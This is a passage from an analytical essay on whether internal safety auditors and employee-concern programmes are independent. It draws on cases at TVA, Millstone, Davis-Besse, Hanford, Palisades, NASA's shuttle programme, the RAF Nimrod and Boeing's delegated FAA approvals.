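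The agency did report two sets of interviews. In June 2019 inspectors spoke to 12 members of Nuclear Oversight, all of whom were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns through at least one route, such as a supervisor, the concerns programme, the Inspector General or the NRC itself. This does not contradict the Inspector General's findings, because someone who trusted only the NRC would still meet that standard. The group would probably have met it in 2018 too, when all 39 staff said they would report a nuclear safety problem but 12 of them were afraid to raise other concerns.

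The NRC also described the 12 as more than half of the group, which implies fewer than 24 members. The Inspector General's office had counted 48 a year earlier. Either the group had lost more than half its members or the NRC inspectors were counting only part of it.

The second set of interviews is more relevant to the reorganisation. In late spring 2019, inspectors asked staff at all three plants and at headquarters about the changes and found no discernible effect on their willingness to raise nuclear safety concerns or to use the programme. TVA had announced the new programme only in May and was still introducing it in June. Inspectors could have detected alarm at the announcement, and they did not, but few employees could yet have taken a concern to a new representative or heard what happened to somebody who had.

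### Complaints, a lawsuit and a withdrawn penalty

The News Courier's *NRC questioned over nuke oversight* (2019) shows that the displaced staff had hired a lawyer by the summer of 2019 but had not sued, contrary to some early news reports. Three of them, Melody Babb, Deanna Fults and Mark Richerson, filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department that November. The News Courier's *OSHA FILING* (2019) reports their claim that TVA had forced them into much less valuable positions.

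The same three people sued TVA in federal court in May 2022. According to 3B Media News (2022), they alleged that TVA had removed and publicly humiliated them for reporting safety concerns and intimidation to the NRC and the Inspector General, and had "handpicked" the people who ran the new programme. The court docket on PacerMonitor (2022) shows that they served TVA in June. Its entries for that summer are procedural and do not show whether the claims are true.

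The timing of one disclosure gives their account only limited support. Fults emailed her memo about the two dismissals to an NRC official on 23 May 2019, at the official's request. TVA had announced the new programme nine days earlier, so her email cannot have prompted the decision. But the memo was eight months old by then, and managers already knew that the concerns staff had questioned the dismissals.

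The NRC's initial response, in August 2020, was to propose a $606,942 penalty against TVA over its treatment of employees who raised concerns and to bar a senior TVA executive from NRC-licensed work for five years. The NRC (2020) based these actions on investigations which found that two former employees had suffered after raising concerns about a chilled work environment. One of them, a former Sequoyah employee, had also filed complaints with the concerns programme, according to TVA's *Answer to Notice of Violation (EA-20-06 and EA-20-07)*.

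In November 2021 the NRC withdrew its case against TVA, including the penalty (*Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*, 2021). Accounts of TVA that cite the penalty without the withdrawal are misleading. The withdrawal does not cancel the Labor Department's finding, which rests on a different law.

### The five tests before and after

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
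|---|---|---|
| Career | Senior manager, then the vice president of Nuclear Oversight | Apparently the same vice president, who had just overseen the removal of the previous staff |
| Unedited findings | The programme's senior manager; one of four staff had felt pressure to change a report | No announced change |
| Scope and access | Safety issues and differing views of all kinds; staff had to ask for a relevant personnel report | Same range of issues, with more time among workers |
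| Closing or publishing | The programme investigated and ruled on retaliation claims | Line management to solve most concerns; the programme a "secondary path" |
| When overruled | Memo to a superior, then the Inspector General or the NRC | The same outside routes |

The career test shows the largest difference, even though the reporting line probably stayed the same. Before 2019, concerns staff could only guess what might happen if they annoyed senior managers. Their successors knew that the nuclear organisation could replace the whole programme at once, and that the NRC would not stop it. They could conclude this even if TVA had described its motives accurately. A rule that only the board could remove concerns staff would have forced managers to first persuade people outside the nuclear organisation.

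Because of the reorganisation, the five people lost their posts, along with the contacts and knowledge of old cases they had built up, in Richerson's case over 15 years at the company. It also led to the retaliation complaint and the lawsuit. The chilled work environment at Watts Bar, the fear the Inspector General's office recorded in 2016 and 2018, and the dismissal that the Labor Department ruled on all came before the reorganisation, so it did not cause them. They show that staff in a concerns programme outside the plants' reporting lines can still be afraid of the managers above them.

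The effect on TVA's other employees is much less certain. The company was also carrying out the corrective actions it had agreed to in 2017, so an improvement after 2019 could have come from those. A fall in the number of concerns would be just as hard to interpret, especially because the new representatives were supposed to resolve problems before they became formal reports. The evidence about the change dates from 2022 or earlier, so it cannot show how well the programme works in 2026.

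The most direct check would be for the Inspector General's office to ask the new representatives the same questions it asked in 2016 and 2018. Because there are only five representatives, one different answer would change the result by 20 percentage points. The evaluators would therefore also need to ask workers at each plant whether they had used the new programme and what happened when they did.

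## Millstone, Davis-Besse, Hanford and Palisades

When TVA replaced its concerns staff in 2019, the NRC let the company decide how the programme should work. The NRC had been much firmer in October 1996 with the owner of Millstone, a nuclear station with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut. It ordered the owner to hire an outside organisation to oversee how it handled employee concerns, and kept the reactors shut in the meantime.

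### An outside overseer at Millstone

The three reactors had shut down one after another between November 1995 and March 1996. Investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC all found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). The NRC imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million, and paying for repairs without income from the reactors nearly bankrupted the parent company.

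Millstone had a concerns programme, but a company review in January 1996 concluded that it did not work. Earlier reviews had correctly identified this since 1991, but the company had not acted on them effectively. Managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns rather than reward them, and executives had never properly supported the programme. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) cites these reviews at length, along with an average of 42 allegations a year that had gone to the regulator instead of the programme.

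The order gave the company 60 days to write a plan for dealing with safety issues and protecting the people who raised them. Within 30 days it also had to propose an overseer for the NRC to approve. Nobody in the overseeing organisation could have been directly involved in the work under review, and its staff would have free access to the site. The overseer had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least once a quarter, and the company had to respond to every recommendation. Oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied, so the company could not end it alone.

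These terms meet most of the five tests of independence. The company chose whom to propose, which is the usual weakness of a hired consultant, but it could not soften a finding before the regulator read it.

The overseer was supposed to direct employees to existing concern channels, not become a rival one. If an employee brought it a safety concern, it had to encourage that person to go to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the employee refused both, the overseer would pass the concern to the NRC. It had to limit who learned the employee's name, but it could not withhold the name from the NRC. Presumably the NRC wanted employees to rely on a channel that would still exist after the overseer had left.

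The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, which the NRC approved conditionally in April 1997. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes the firm's method. Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture and compared the site with them, using structured interviews, observation of daily work and reviews of the company's programmes. It interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. It also discussed its findings with the company and the NRC at meetings near the site that were open to the public. There had been about a dozen of these meetings by January 1999, according to an NRC briefing.

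The company set four success criteria for restart, and Little Harbor used its 12 attributes to judge progress on each. NRC staff separately assessed whether employees knew about the concerns programme and whether the programme kept reports confidential, handled them promptly, put the most serious first and told people what had happened to their concerns. A panel of Millstone employees also had to approve the restart. It surveyed about 300 people each quarter and reported to the chief executive of the nuclear business.

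By April 1998 the concerns programme had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25, though about 15 of them were contractors. It received about 14 concerns a month in 1997. NRC evaluators read 18 of its case files and found that investigators had protected identities and reached conclusions that the evidence supported, although they had closed one case too early. Little Harbor judged the company ready for restart on all four criteria.

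The company's count of "focus areas", parts of the site where people had trouble raising concerns, fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. But the company had stopped listing areas where it caught a problem early, and the NRC staff warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

Employees also rated their supervisors' leadership on a scale from 1 to 8. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997. About 90% of the gain came before July 1997, when the NRC approved Little Harbor's working plan. The company had started on its own plan in February, and employees may also have responded to the shutdown and the order. The ratings measure opinions of supervisors, which may differ from willingness to report a danger.

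Managers repeated old mistakes despite oversight. In the summer of 1997, the company took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then concluded that this was wrong and reversed it. After this and a dispute in the training department, it set up a board to review proposed reprimands, demotions and dismissals before they took effect. Such a board can prevent retaliation, whereas an employee who goes to court usually seeks a remedy after the harm.

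Late in 1997 the company also moved the concerns programme out of Nuclear Oversight, the kind of department where TVA later kept its own programme. The programme's director now reported to a vice president for human services, who reported to the vice president of operations. The NRC staff still judged the programme sufficiently independent, even though the head of operations was responsible for output. The employee panel, which audited the programme and reported to the chief executive, and Little Harbor, which was still on site, may have compensated for the weaker reporting line.

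In May 1998 the Commission accepted that the improvements supported restarting Unit 3, provided that Little Harbor continued its oversight (NRC, 1999). The NRC lifted the order early the next year. In his comments on SECY-99-010, Commissioner Diaz agreed with the staff that the company had sustained a good environment for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor (Diaz, 1999). The company still had to keep Little Harbor on, and NRC staff carried out further inspections.

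Seven months is a short trial after years of failure, but the record supports the view that a discredited channel can recover. Little Harbor's contribution is harder to isolate because it arrived along with new managers, several times as many staff handling concerns, and a regulator that would not let the reactors run. A consultant with the same skills would have had much less influence over a company whose plant was already earning money.

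### What the auditors missed at Davis-Besse

Many people at Millstone knew about problems and kept quiet. At Davis-Besse, a reactor near Toledo, Ohio, the auditors appear to have believed that a serious problem was under control.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks through a crack and evaporates, it leaves acid behind, and wet, concentrated acid eats through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel found that acid had made a cavity in its steel lid. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the bottom of the cavity only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick remained. That lining had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

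Davis-Besse had a programme for controlling boric acid corrosion and a quality assurance department to audit it. The federal quality assurance rule barred the auditors from having direct responsibility for the work they checked. Their audit of the refuelling shutdown in 2000 nevertheless praised the engineers for persisting until they had thoroughly cleaned the reactor lid. The engineers had left some of the deposits in place, and a cavity in the lid was probably growing underneath.

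One reason for the mistake is that the plant's records described the cleaning as complete, so an auditor who checked them only against other paperwork would have found no discrepancy. The crew had photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Comparing these with the cleaning record would have given an auditor grounds for a finding, much as checking the gate log did in the weld example.

The auditors also seem to have believed the same wrong explanation as the engineers. Leaks from joints above the lid had left boric acid there before, and staff thought dry deposits on a hot surface did little harm. Fine rust and boric acid kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, and crews repeatedly had to clean the air coolers inside the reactor building. Different groups dealt with these problems, and nobody connected the signs in time.

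Money and convenience also played a part. Staff could see and reach the lid only through small openings, and managers had been postponing a plan to cut larger ones since the early 1990s. FirstEnergy, the owner, concluded in its 2002 reviews that the plant had put production first and aimed for minimum compliance with the rules. It also found that its quality assurance staff had much the same standards as the people they audited.

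FirstEnergy later appointed a vice president for oversight who reported to the head of its nuclear business and had access to the board's nuclear committee. This arrangement would help an auditor whose findings managers were suppressing. It would have done little in 2000, because auditors who thought the lid was clean would have told the board so. The five tests of independence assume that the checker has found a problem, so a plant needs to test its auditors' competence separately, as Davis-Besse illustrates.

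External oversight was not much more effective. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the regulator, the company and the wider industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's Inspector General found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

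Dishonesty also contributed. Federal juries later convicted two former plant workers of misleading the NRC about the condition of the lid and the earlier inspections. False statements to a regulator can also mislead internal auditors, so poor judgement does not fully explain the auditors' failure.

### Contractors' channels at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State holds about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, left over from making plutonium for nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department hired the engineering company Bechtel to build the Waste Treatment Plant, which would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS as its main subcontractor. The NRC does not license the plant. The Energy Department both sets the safety rules and pays the contractors, so an employee who distrusts the contractors' concerns programmes has to appeal to a customer that wants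 the plant finished on schedule.

In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, who managed research on the project for URS, questioned whether the plant's mixing equipment could keep heavy waste moving. If it could not, solids containing plutonium might settle and flammable hydrogen might collect. Bechtel was trying to close the mixing question by the end of June, and Tamosaitis later said that part of its fee depended on doing so. At the start of July, managers removed him from the project. The companies denied retaliating.

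Tamosaitis took his complaint to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Secretary. The Board can investigate and publish recommendations, which the Secretary must answer, but it cannot order changes. Its staff interviewed 45 witnesses and collected more than 30,000 pages of documents.

In Recommendation 2011-1, issued in June 2011, the Board concluded that the project's safety culture was flawed. It blamed managers at both the department and its contractors for discouraging people from reporting technical safety concerns and for slowing their resolution. It also reported that senior department officials had rebuked an expert witness over testimony at one of the Board's public hearings. If that account is right, even someone who bypassed the contractors could expect to be rebuked.

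The Board asked Energy Secretary Steven Chu to take direct charge of correcting the culture, find out whether other sites had the same weaknesses, and support the Labor Department's inquiry into Tamosaitis's removal. Chu accepted the recommendation within weeks but disputed some of the findings behind it.

The department's own safety office reviewed the project twice. In 2010 it reported that most of the staff it interviewed felt able to raise concerns, although some did not. In January 2012, with help from outside specialists in safety culture, it found fear of retaliation in some groups and wider doubt about whether employees could openly challenge management decisions. Conditions may have worsened between the two reviews, or the specialists may have asked better questions. Either way, the reassuring 2010 result was a poor reason not to act.

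URS dismissed Tamosaitis in 2013. A federal appeals court revived his lawsuit against the company in 2014, and he settled the following year for $4.1 million, with no admission of wrongdoing. The settlement does not establish why managers removed him. His concern was serious, since the department had stopped work on parts of the plant in 2012 because of unresolved technical problems, including mixing. The dispute lasted about five years, and that delay would have affected colleagues' willingness to raise concerns more than the payment did.

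In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Department of Energy protected contractor employees at its nuclear sites. The department had relied partly on contractors to assess their own openness to concerns, and the auditors thought the assessment methods had probably made the results too favourable. The department had not clearly defined what evidence would prove a chilled work environment or what it would do to a contractor that created one. In 20 years it had issued two notices of violation for retaliation.

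A contractor that runs and assesses its own concerns programme controls both the channel and the evidence of how well it works. The Energy Department could have corrected for this by repeating some of the assessments with its own interviewers, as the college staff in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings.

### Frightened auditors at Palisades

The Palisades reactor in Covert, Michigan, closed in 2022 and would be the first in the United States to restart after entering decommissioning. Its owner, Holtec International, was still preparing it for service when NRC inspectors arrived on 20 July 2026 to examine whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Routine inspections and other information had suggested that some did not.

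The NRC finished its inspection on 3 September and published the results in October in its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). It found that most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns without fear of retaliation. However, it found a chilled work environment in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where employees were hesitant to use all the available routes for raising concerns. It identified no violations and no other significant safety issues.

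Fear among auditors may hide more problems than fear among operators, because auditors check work throughout the plant. The supply chain department, which buys parts, also acts as a check by rejecting components that do not meet the specification. The NRC evidently did not treat the fear in these departments as a breach of the federal rule, which requires "organizational freedom" for people who do such checks.

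A survey of the whole site could easily have missed the problem. In a workforce of 1,000, everyone in two departments totalling 60 people could be afraid to speak up, and 94% of employees would still say they felt free to do so. The result would look excellent even though the other 6% included the plant's auditors.

Managers had earlier chances to notice the problem. The NRC wrote that the plant's problem-tracking system, its employee concerns programme and other sources had all contained relevant information, but that the actions taken by the time of the inspection had not worked. The NRC had written much the same to TVA about Watts Bar ten years earlier.

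The regulator remained confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart, citing independent verification of work, oversight by supervisors and cooperation between departments. The letter does not specify who does the independent verification. If quality assurance staff do some of it, the plant is relying partly on the people who are afraid. Supervisors may also be among the people employees fear.

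The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) quotes Arnie Gundersen, an engineer who advises a group opposed to the restart, as claiming that more than half of the staff in the two departments expected to lose their jobs if they raised concerns. This goes further than the NRC's letter, which gives no such proportion and describes a milder problem, that staff hesitated to use every route for raising concerns.

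Palisades had similar trouble in 2014 under a previous owner, Entergy. That year, 29 security officers told the NRC they were uncomfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from supervisors, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades* (2014). The NRC thought the culture had improved in other parts of the plant. The sale to Holtec, the closure and the different departments involved make it hard to link the 2014 problems directly to those in 2026, but in both years the fear was concentrated in particular groups.

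The NRC asked Holtec to have an independent organisation evaluate the work environment, and to submit a plan for the evaluation within 30 days. The plan had to cover how the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned, whether other departments had the same problem, and how Holtec would measure any improvement.

Holtec has since submitted the plan. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* reports that the evaluators will interview workers in December, issue a report in January and return to workers in February. People at the site may help with records and scheduling, but they may not choose whom the team interviews, sit in on confidential interviews or change the findings. Holtec has also held town hall meetings and put up posters to encourage reporting. These can tell employees where to go with concerns but give them little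 reason to believe that reporting is safe.

The arrangements are lighter than those at Millstone, where the problems were also much more widespread.

| | Millstone, from 1996 | Palisades, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NRC order | NRC request |
| Choice of outsiders | Company proposed, NRC approved | Company set up the team and sent the NRC its plan |
| Findings | To the NRC and the company at the same time | Site staff may not alter them |
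| Duration | Until the NRC was satisfied | Interviews, a report and a follow-up over about three months |
| Restart | Not until the company had met the order's requirements | NRC expects no adverse effect |

The limits on site staff are good protection against edited findings. But Holtec promises only that evaluators will be independent "of the affected departments", not of Holtec, and executives outside those departments may have helped to cause the fear. The February follow-up is also early, because an auditor who writes an unwelcome finding in January will probably not know by then how it will affect their next appraisal.

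A fuel assembly also tipped over during loading at the plant on 30 August, and crews recovered it in October, according to The National's *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (2026). The NRC has not linked the accident to the two chilled departments. By the time Holtec submitted its plan, the reactor contained fuel but was not yet generating power.

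### Fewer hours of outside inspection

Routine inspection helped reveal the problem at Palisades, and in 2026 the NRC proposed to cut the hours its inspectors spend at reactors. The NRC (2026) procedure for examining how plants find and fix problems, issued on 1 September, still covers the subjects most relevant to internal checking. Inspectors evaluate a company's own audits and confirm that its staff can raise concerns safely. However, the NRC can keep these subjects in the procedure and give inspectors less time for them.

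In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, an embedded auditor reports a defect only if the chance of being caught concealing it is above 15%. If inspectors examine one case in five and always spot concealment, that chance is 20% and the auditor reports the defect. If the inspectors lose a third of their hours and examine a third fewer cases, the chance falls to about 13% and the auditor stays silent. Choosing samples better could offset some of the lost time. Still, a cut in outside inspection can do more harm to a company that relies on embedded auditors than to one whose auditors work for somebody else.

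### How sites come to have case reports

Investigators wrote about these four sites because something had gone wrong or employees had complained, so readers can easily mistake a feature the sites share for a cause. Suppose auditors report to the site manager at 80 of 100 plants, and ten plants have a serious failure. Even if this reporting line has no effect on failures, about eight of those ten plants will have it, and it will look like a cause in eight of the ten case reports.

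After the cavity at Davis-Besse was discovered, the NRC had the owners of similar American reactors check their vessel lids, and none reported a cavity on that scale. All of them worked under the same quality assurance rule, so the rule cannot explain why Davis-Besse was different. The comparison is only partial, because nobody investigated the other plants' audit departments in nearly as much detail. Some may have been equally weak, but their plants had no such leak.

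Hindsight is another difficulty, because the clogged filters at Davis-Besse look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the cavity. Staff there were dealing with them among many other faults that came to nothing. The investigators may also have an interest in the result. The NRC judged the recovery of a plant that it had failed to correct for years, and the company at Millstone needed a favourable report before it could earn money again.

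Davis-Besse shows that formally independent auditors can miss a serious danger, and Millstone shows that a distrusted channel can recover. Estimating how often either happens requires evidence from plants that nobody had reason to suspect. Routine inspections are one of the few sources of such evidence, because inspectors ask about audits and about fear of retaliation whether or not a plant has a known problem.

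## Accident inquiries at NASA, the Royal Air Force and Boeing

Inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles, a British military aircraft and two Boeing airliners all looked at who the safety checkers worked for. The investigators could read internal documents and question witnesses at length, which few researchers can do inside a company. But they knew from the start which decisions had turned out badly.

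### Challenger's absent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters because rubber O-rings had failed to seal it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued in a teleconference that the cold made a launch unsafe, but their managers overruled them.

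The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality assurance engineer to the pre-launch teleconference, and none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety and quality offices reported to the managers who prepared the shuttles for launch. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. NASA's chief engineer in Washington was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

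The commission also found failures that these reporting lines do not easily explain. NASA found only one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint in its first nine shuttle flights, but it found problems on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, said his staff had the data but had not put them together in a way that showed the trend. He did not say that anyone had suppressed them. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson centre in Houston had himself submitted a change that stopped reports of flight safety problems from reaching the shuttle programme's managers. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

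The reporting lines, the staff numbers and the missed trend are documented, but the commission inferred that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. Elsewhere in the same chapter it wrote only that the accident "might have been avoided". An independent office would still have had to notice the trend and persuade managers to stop flying. Marshall had also been cutting its safety staff while the number of flights rose, and an understaffed office could have missed the trend even if it had been independent.

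After the inquiry, NASA created a headquarters safety office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. He reported directly to the NASA administrator, the head of the agency.

### Vaughan on information and resources

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why none of NASA's safety bodies had stopped the Challenger launch. Her 1990 article *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* examined the internal safety programme, a crew safety panel staffed mainly from Johnson Space Center, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

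Vaughan attributed their weakness to autonomy and interdependence. Because organisations are autonomous, an outside regulator cannot easily see what happens inside them and must rely on their staff to supply and interpret information. Because organisations are also interdependent, a regulator that needs cooperation, budgets or skilled people from the organisation it checks tends to negotiate instead of imposing penalties. Internal regulators have better access but depend more on the organisation for resources, and they may also depend on its engineers to explain which problems matter. Economic models describe a similar trade-off between information and independence.

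The histories of the two panels fit her account. The outside panel had at most nine members and covered subjects ranging from spare parts to landing gear. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the design of the booster joint. The crew safety panel was closer to the work and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but it reported to the shuttle programme's own control board. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group, which did not take over its functions.

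In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a later article that also uses the Challenger launch as its case, Vaughan criticised the idea that punishment deters misconduct in organisations. That idea assumes that people weigh the consequences of breaking a rule, and it ignores how they came to see an action as acceptable. If she is right, having safety checkers report to a different manager will achieve little unless they also apply different standards. The auditors at Davis-Besse, for example, shared the engineers' mistaken beliefs about boric acid.

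### Columbia and the safety staff the programme paid for

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but programme managers refused the request.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the 1986 reform had changed headquarters much more than the centres. The new head of safety could set policy but had no direct authority over safety work at the centres. Programmes there "bought" safety services out of their own budgets, so a programme with less money could buy less checking. Kennedy had again placed its safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, the arrangement that the Rogers Commission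 had criticised 17 years earlier. At Johnson, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. The chief ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's manager, and so was partly reviewing their own work.

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but said very little. The board concluded that the staff were ineffective because they had no resources or expertise independent of the programme. This is plausible, but staff who thought the foam was harmless would have been just as quiet. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

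A reorganisation had also weakened the analysis of the damage. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had moved that work from Huntington Beach in California to Houston. In October 2002, before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. That flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They used a computer model called Crater to analyse a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and nobody consulted the California team. The Columbia board could not know whether that team would have changed the outcome.

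### The independent technical authority

As well as a stronger audit office, the Columbia board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority for the shuttle, similar to one it had studied in the US Navy's submarine programmes. In those programmes, engineers outside project management control the technical requirements, and project managers must ask them for exceptions. NASA's authority would have the sole power to grant exceptions, called waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one board member, Stephen Turcotte, said in remarks that the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

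An engineer who controls a safety requirement can refuse to waive it, but an auditor who thinks a waiver is dangerous has to persuade someone else to refuse it. The shuttle programme had 3,233 waivers for hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and more than 36% had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board's evidence that its remedy would work was weaker than its evidence of the problem. It compared NASA with organisations that already had good safety records, such as the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Of the launches the corporation checked, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. But the two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets,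 so the difference in failure rates does not measure the effect of independent checking.

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations, according to SpaceNews. In 2004 he appointed a retired rear admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help set it up. NASA gave the authority to individual engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible either for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for a discipline across the agency. They could not report to a programme manager, and headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as the programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that the chief engineer now had an active part in approving launches, independent of the programme's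 managers and budget.

Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, ended the short-lived warrant system and transferred its authority to the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. In April 2006 he told NASA executives that technical authority would run through the centre directors to the administrator, separately from the programme managers. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were safe, the programme manager would certify that the shuttle met them, and safety staff would certify that the manager had complied.

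Griffin's version put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but it also gave more power to centre directors, who may hesitate to obstruct a programme that employs much of their workforce. Some of the protection survived. A 2008 copy of NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* states that people with technical authority received funding independently of programmes, and that disputes would rise one level at a time, as far as the administrator if necessary.

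NASA had a public dispute in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, overruled them. The shuttle returned safely, but this does not show that he was right, because a launch can be too risky and still succeed. Griffin had, however, heard the objection before he decided, whereas in 2003 engineers' emails about the foam strike on Columbia never reached the team managing the mission.

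NASA (2026) announced in May that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, as part of a realignment intended to speed up its missions. Centre directors still report to him, but the directorates that run the programmes now report to the administrator, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). On paper, the engineering and programme lines still share no superior below the administrator, consistent with the separation of roles described on NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* page. But an engineer who loses an argument with the chief engineer can no longer appeal to the associate administrator, because the same person holds both posts. The change is too recent to show whether this matters in practice.

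### Nimrod XV230 and diluted responsibility

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a compartment with no fire protection.

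In the 1990s the RAF's chief engineer was a senior officer whose job centred on airworthiness. After a defence review in 1998, the Ministry of Defence merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force and gave the new organisation a target of cutting costs by a fifth in five years. Each type of aircraft had a project team whose leader was responsible for airworthiness but also had other duties, such as finding savings and keeping aircraft available, some of which conflicted with it. Haddon-Cave described the process as "cuts, change, dilution and distraction".

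One former senior RAF officer told him that an ambitious officer had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but on top of the budget by 2004. If that is accurate, the reorganisations changed how officers won promotion, even for those whose formal duties stayed the same.

Between 2001 and 2005 the ministry commissioned a Nimrod safety case that should have found the danger. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an aircraft's risks are known and acceptable. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, and the Nimrod project team completed it. QinetiQ, a defence company that had grown out of government laboratories, was the independent adviser.

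Haddon-Cave found that when BAE presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not told the project team how many. QinetiQ could have found this out by reading BAE's reports, but its representative at the main acceptance meeting had not read them. The company still supported signing off the work.

QinetiQ was outside both the RAF and BAE, so it would look fairly independent on an organisation chart. But its customer was the project team that wanted the safety case finished, and QinetiQ had never clarified what it was supposed to check. Nobody repeated a sample of its work, whereas college staff in Gujarat did repeat a sample of the auditors' readings. Many people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, which made the safety case seem like a paperwork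 exercise.

The open hazards and the savings target are well documented. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Careful engineers would probably have found the risk, since the hot duct and the nearby fuel pipes were visible, but preventing the accident would also have required the ministry to act on the finding. His argument that reorganisation and savings contributed to the poor safety case is the hardest to establish. The project team was under pressure from both, but BAE and QinetiQ also did poor work, and they were private companies outside the ministry's reorganisation.

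In April 2010 the ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator outside the chain of command of the armed services and the project teams. It writes the rules for military flying and audits compliance with them. These rules make named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. This addresses the dilution of responsibility, because a duty holder cannot treat safety as another department's job. Since 2015 the authority has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers other military hazards.

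The regulator is still part of the ministry whose aircraft it regulates. Its effect is also hard to measure, because the RAF retired its last Nimrods of this type in March 2010, just before the regulator opened, so the type never flew under the new system.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing has run a unit for this purpose since 2009 under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. The unit's members can approve designs and test results, but Boeing pays them, and many also do ordinary engineering work for the company. The FAA appointed such engineers individually before the scheme, but under it Boeing selected them and the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. Around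 the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff.

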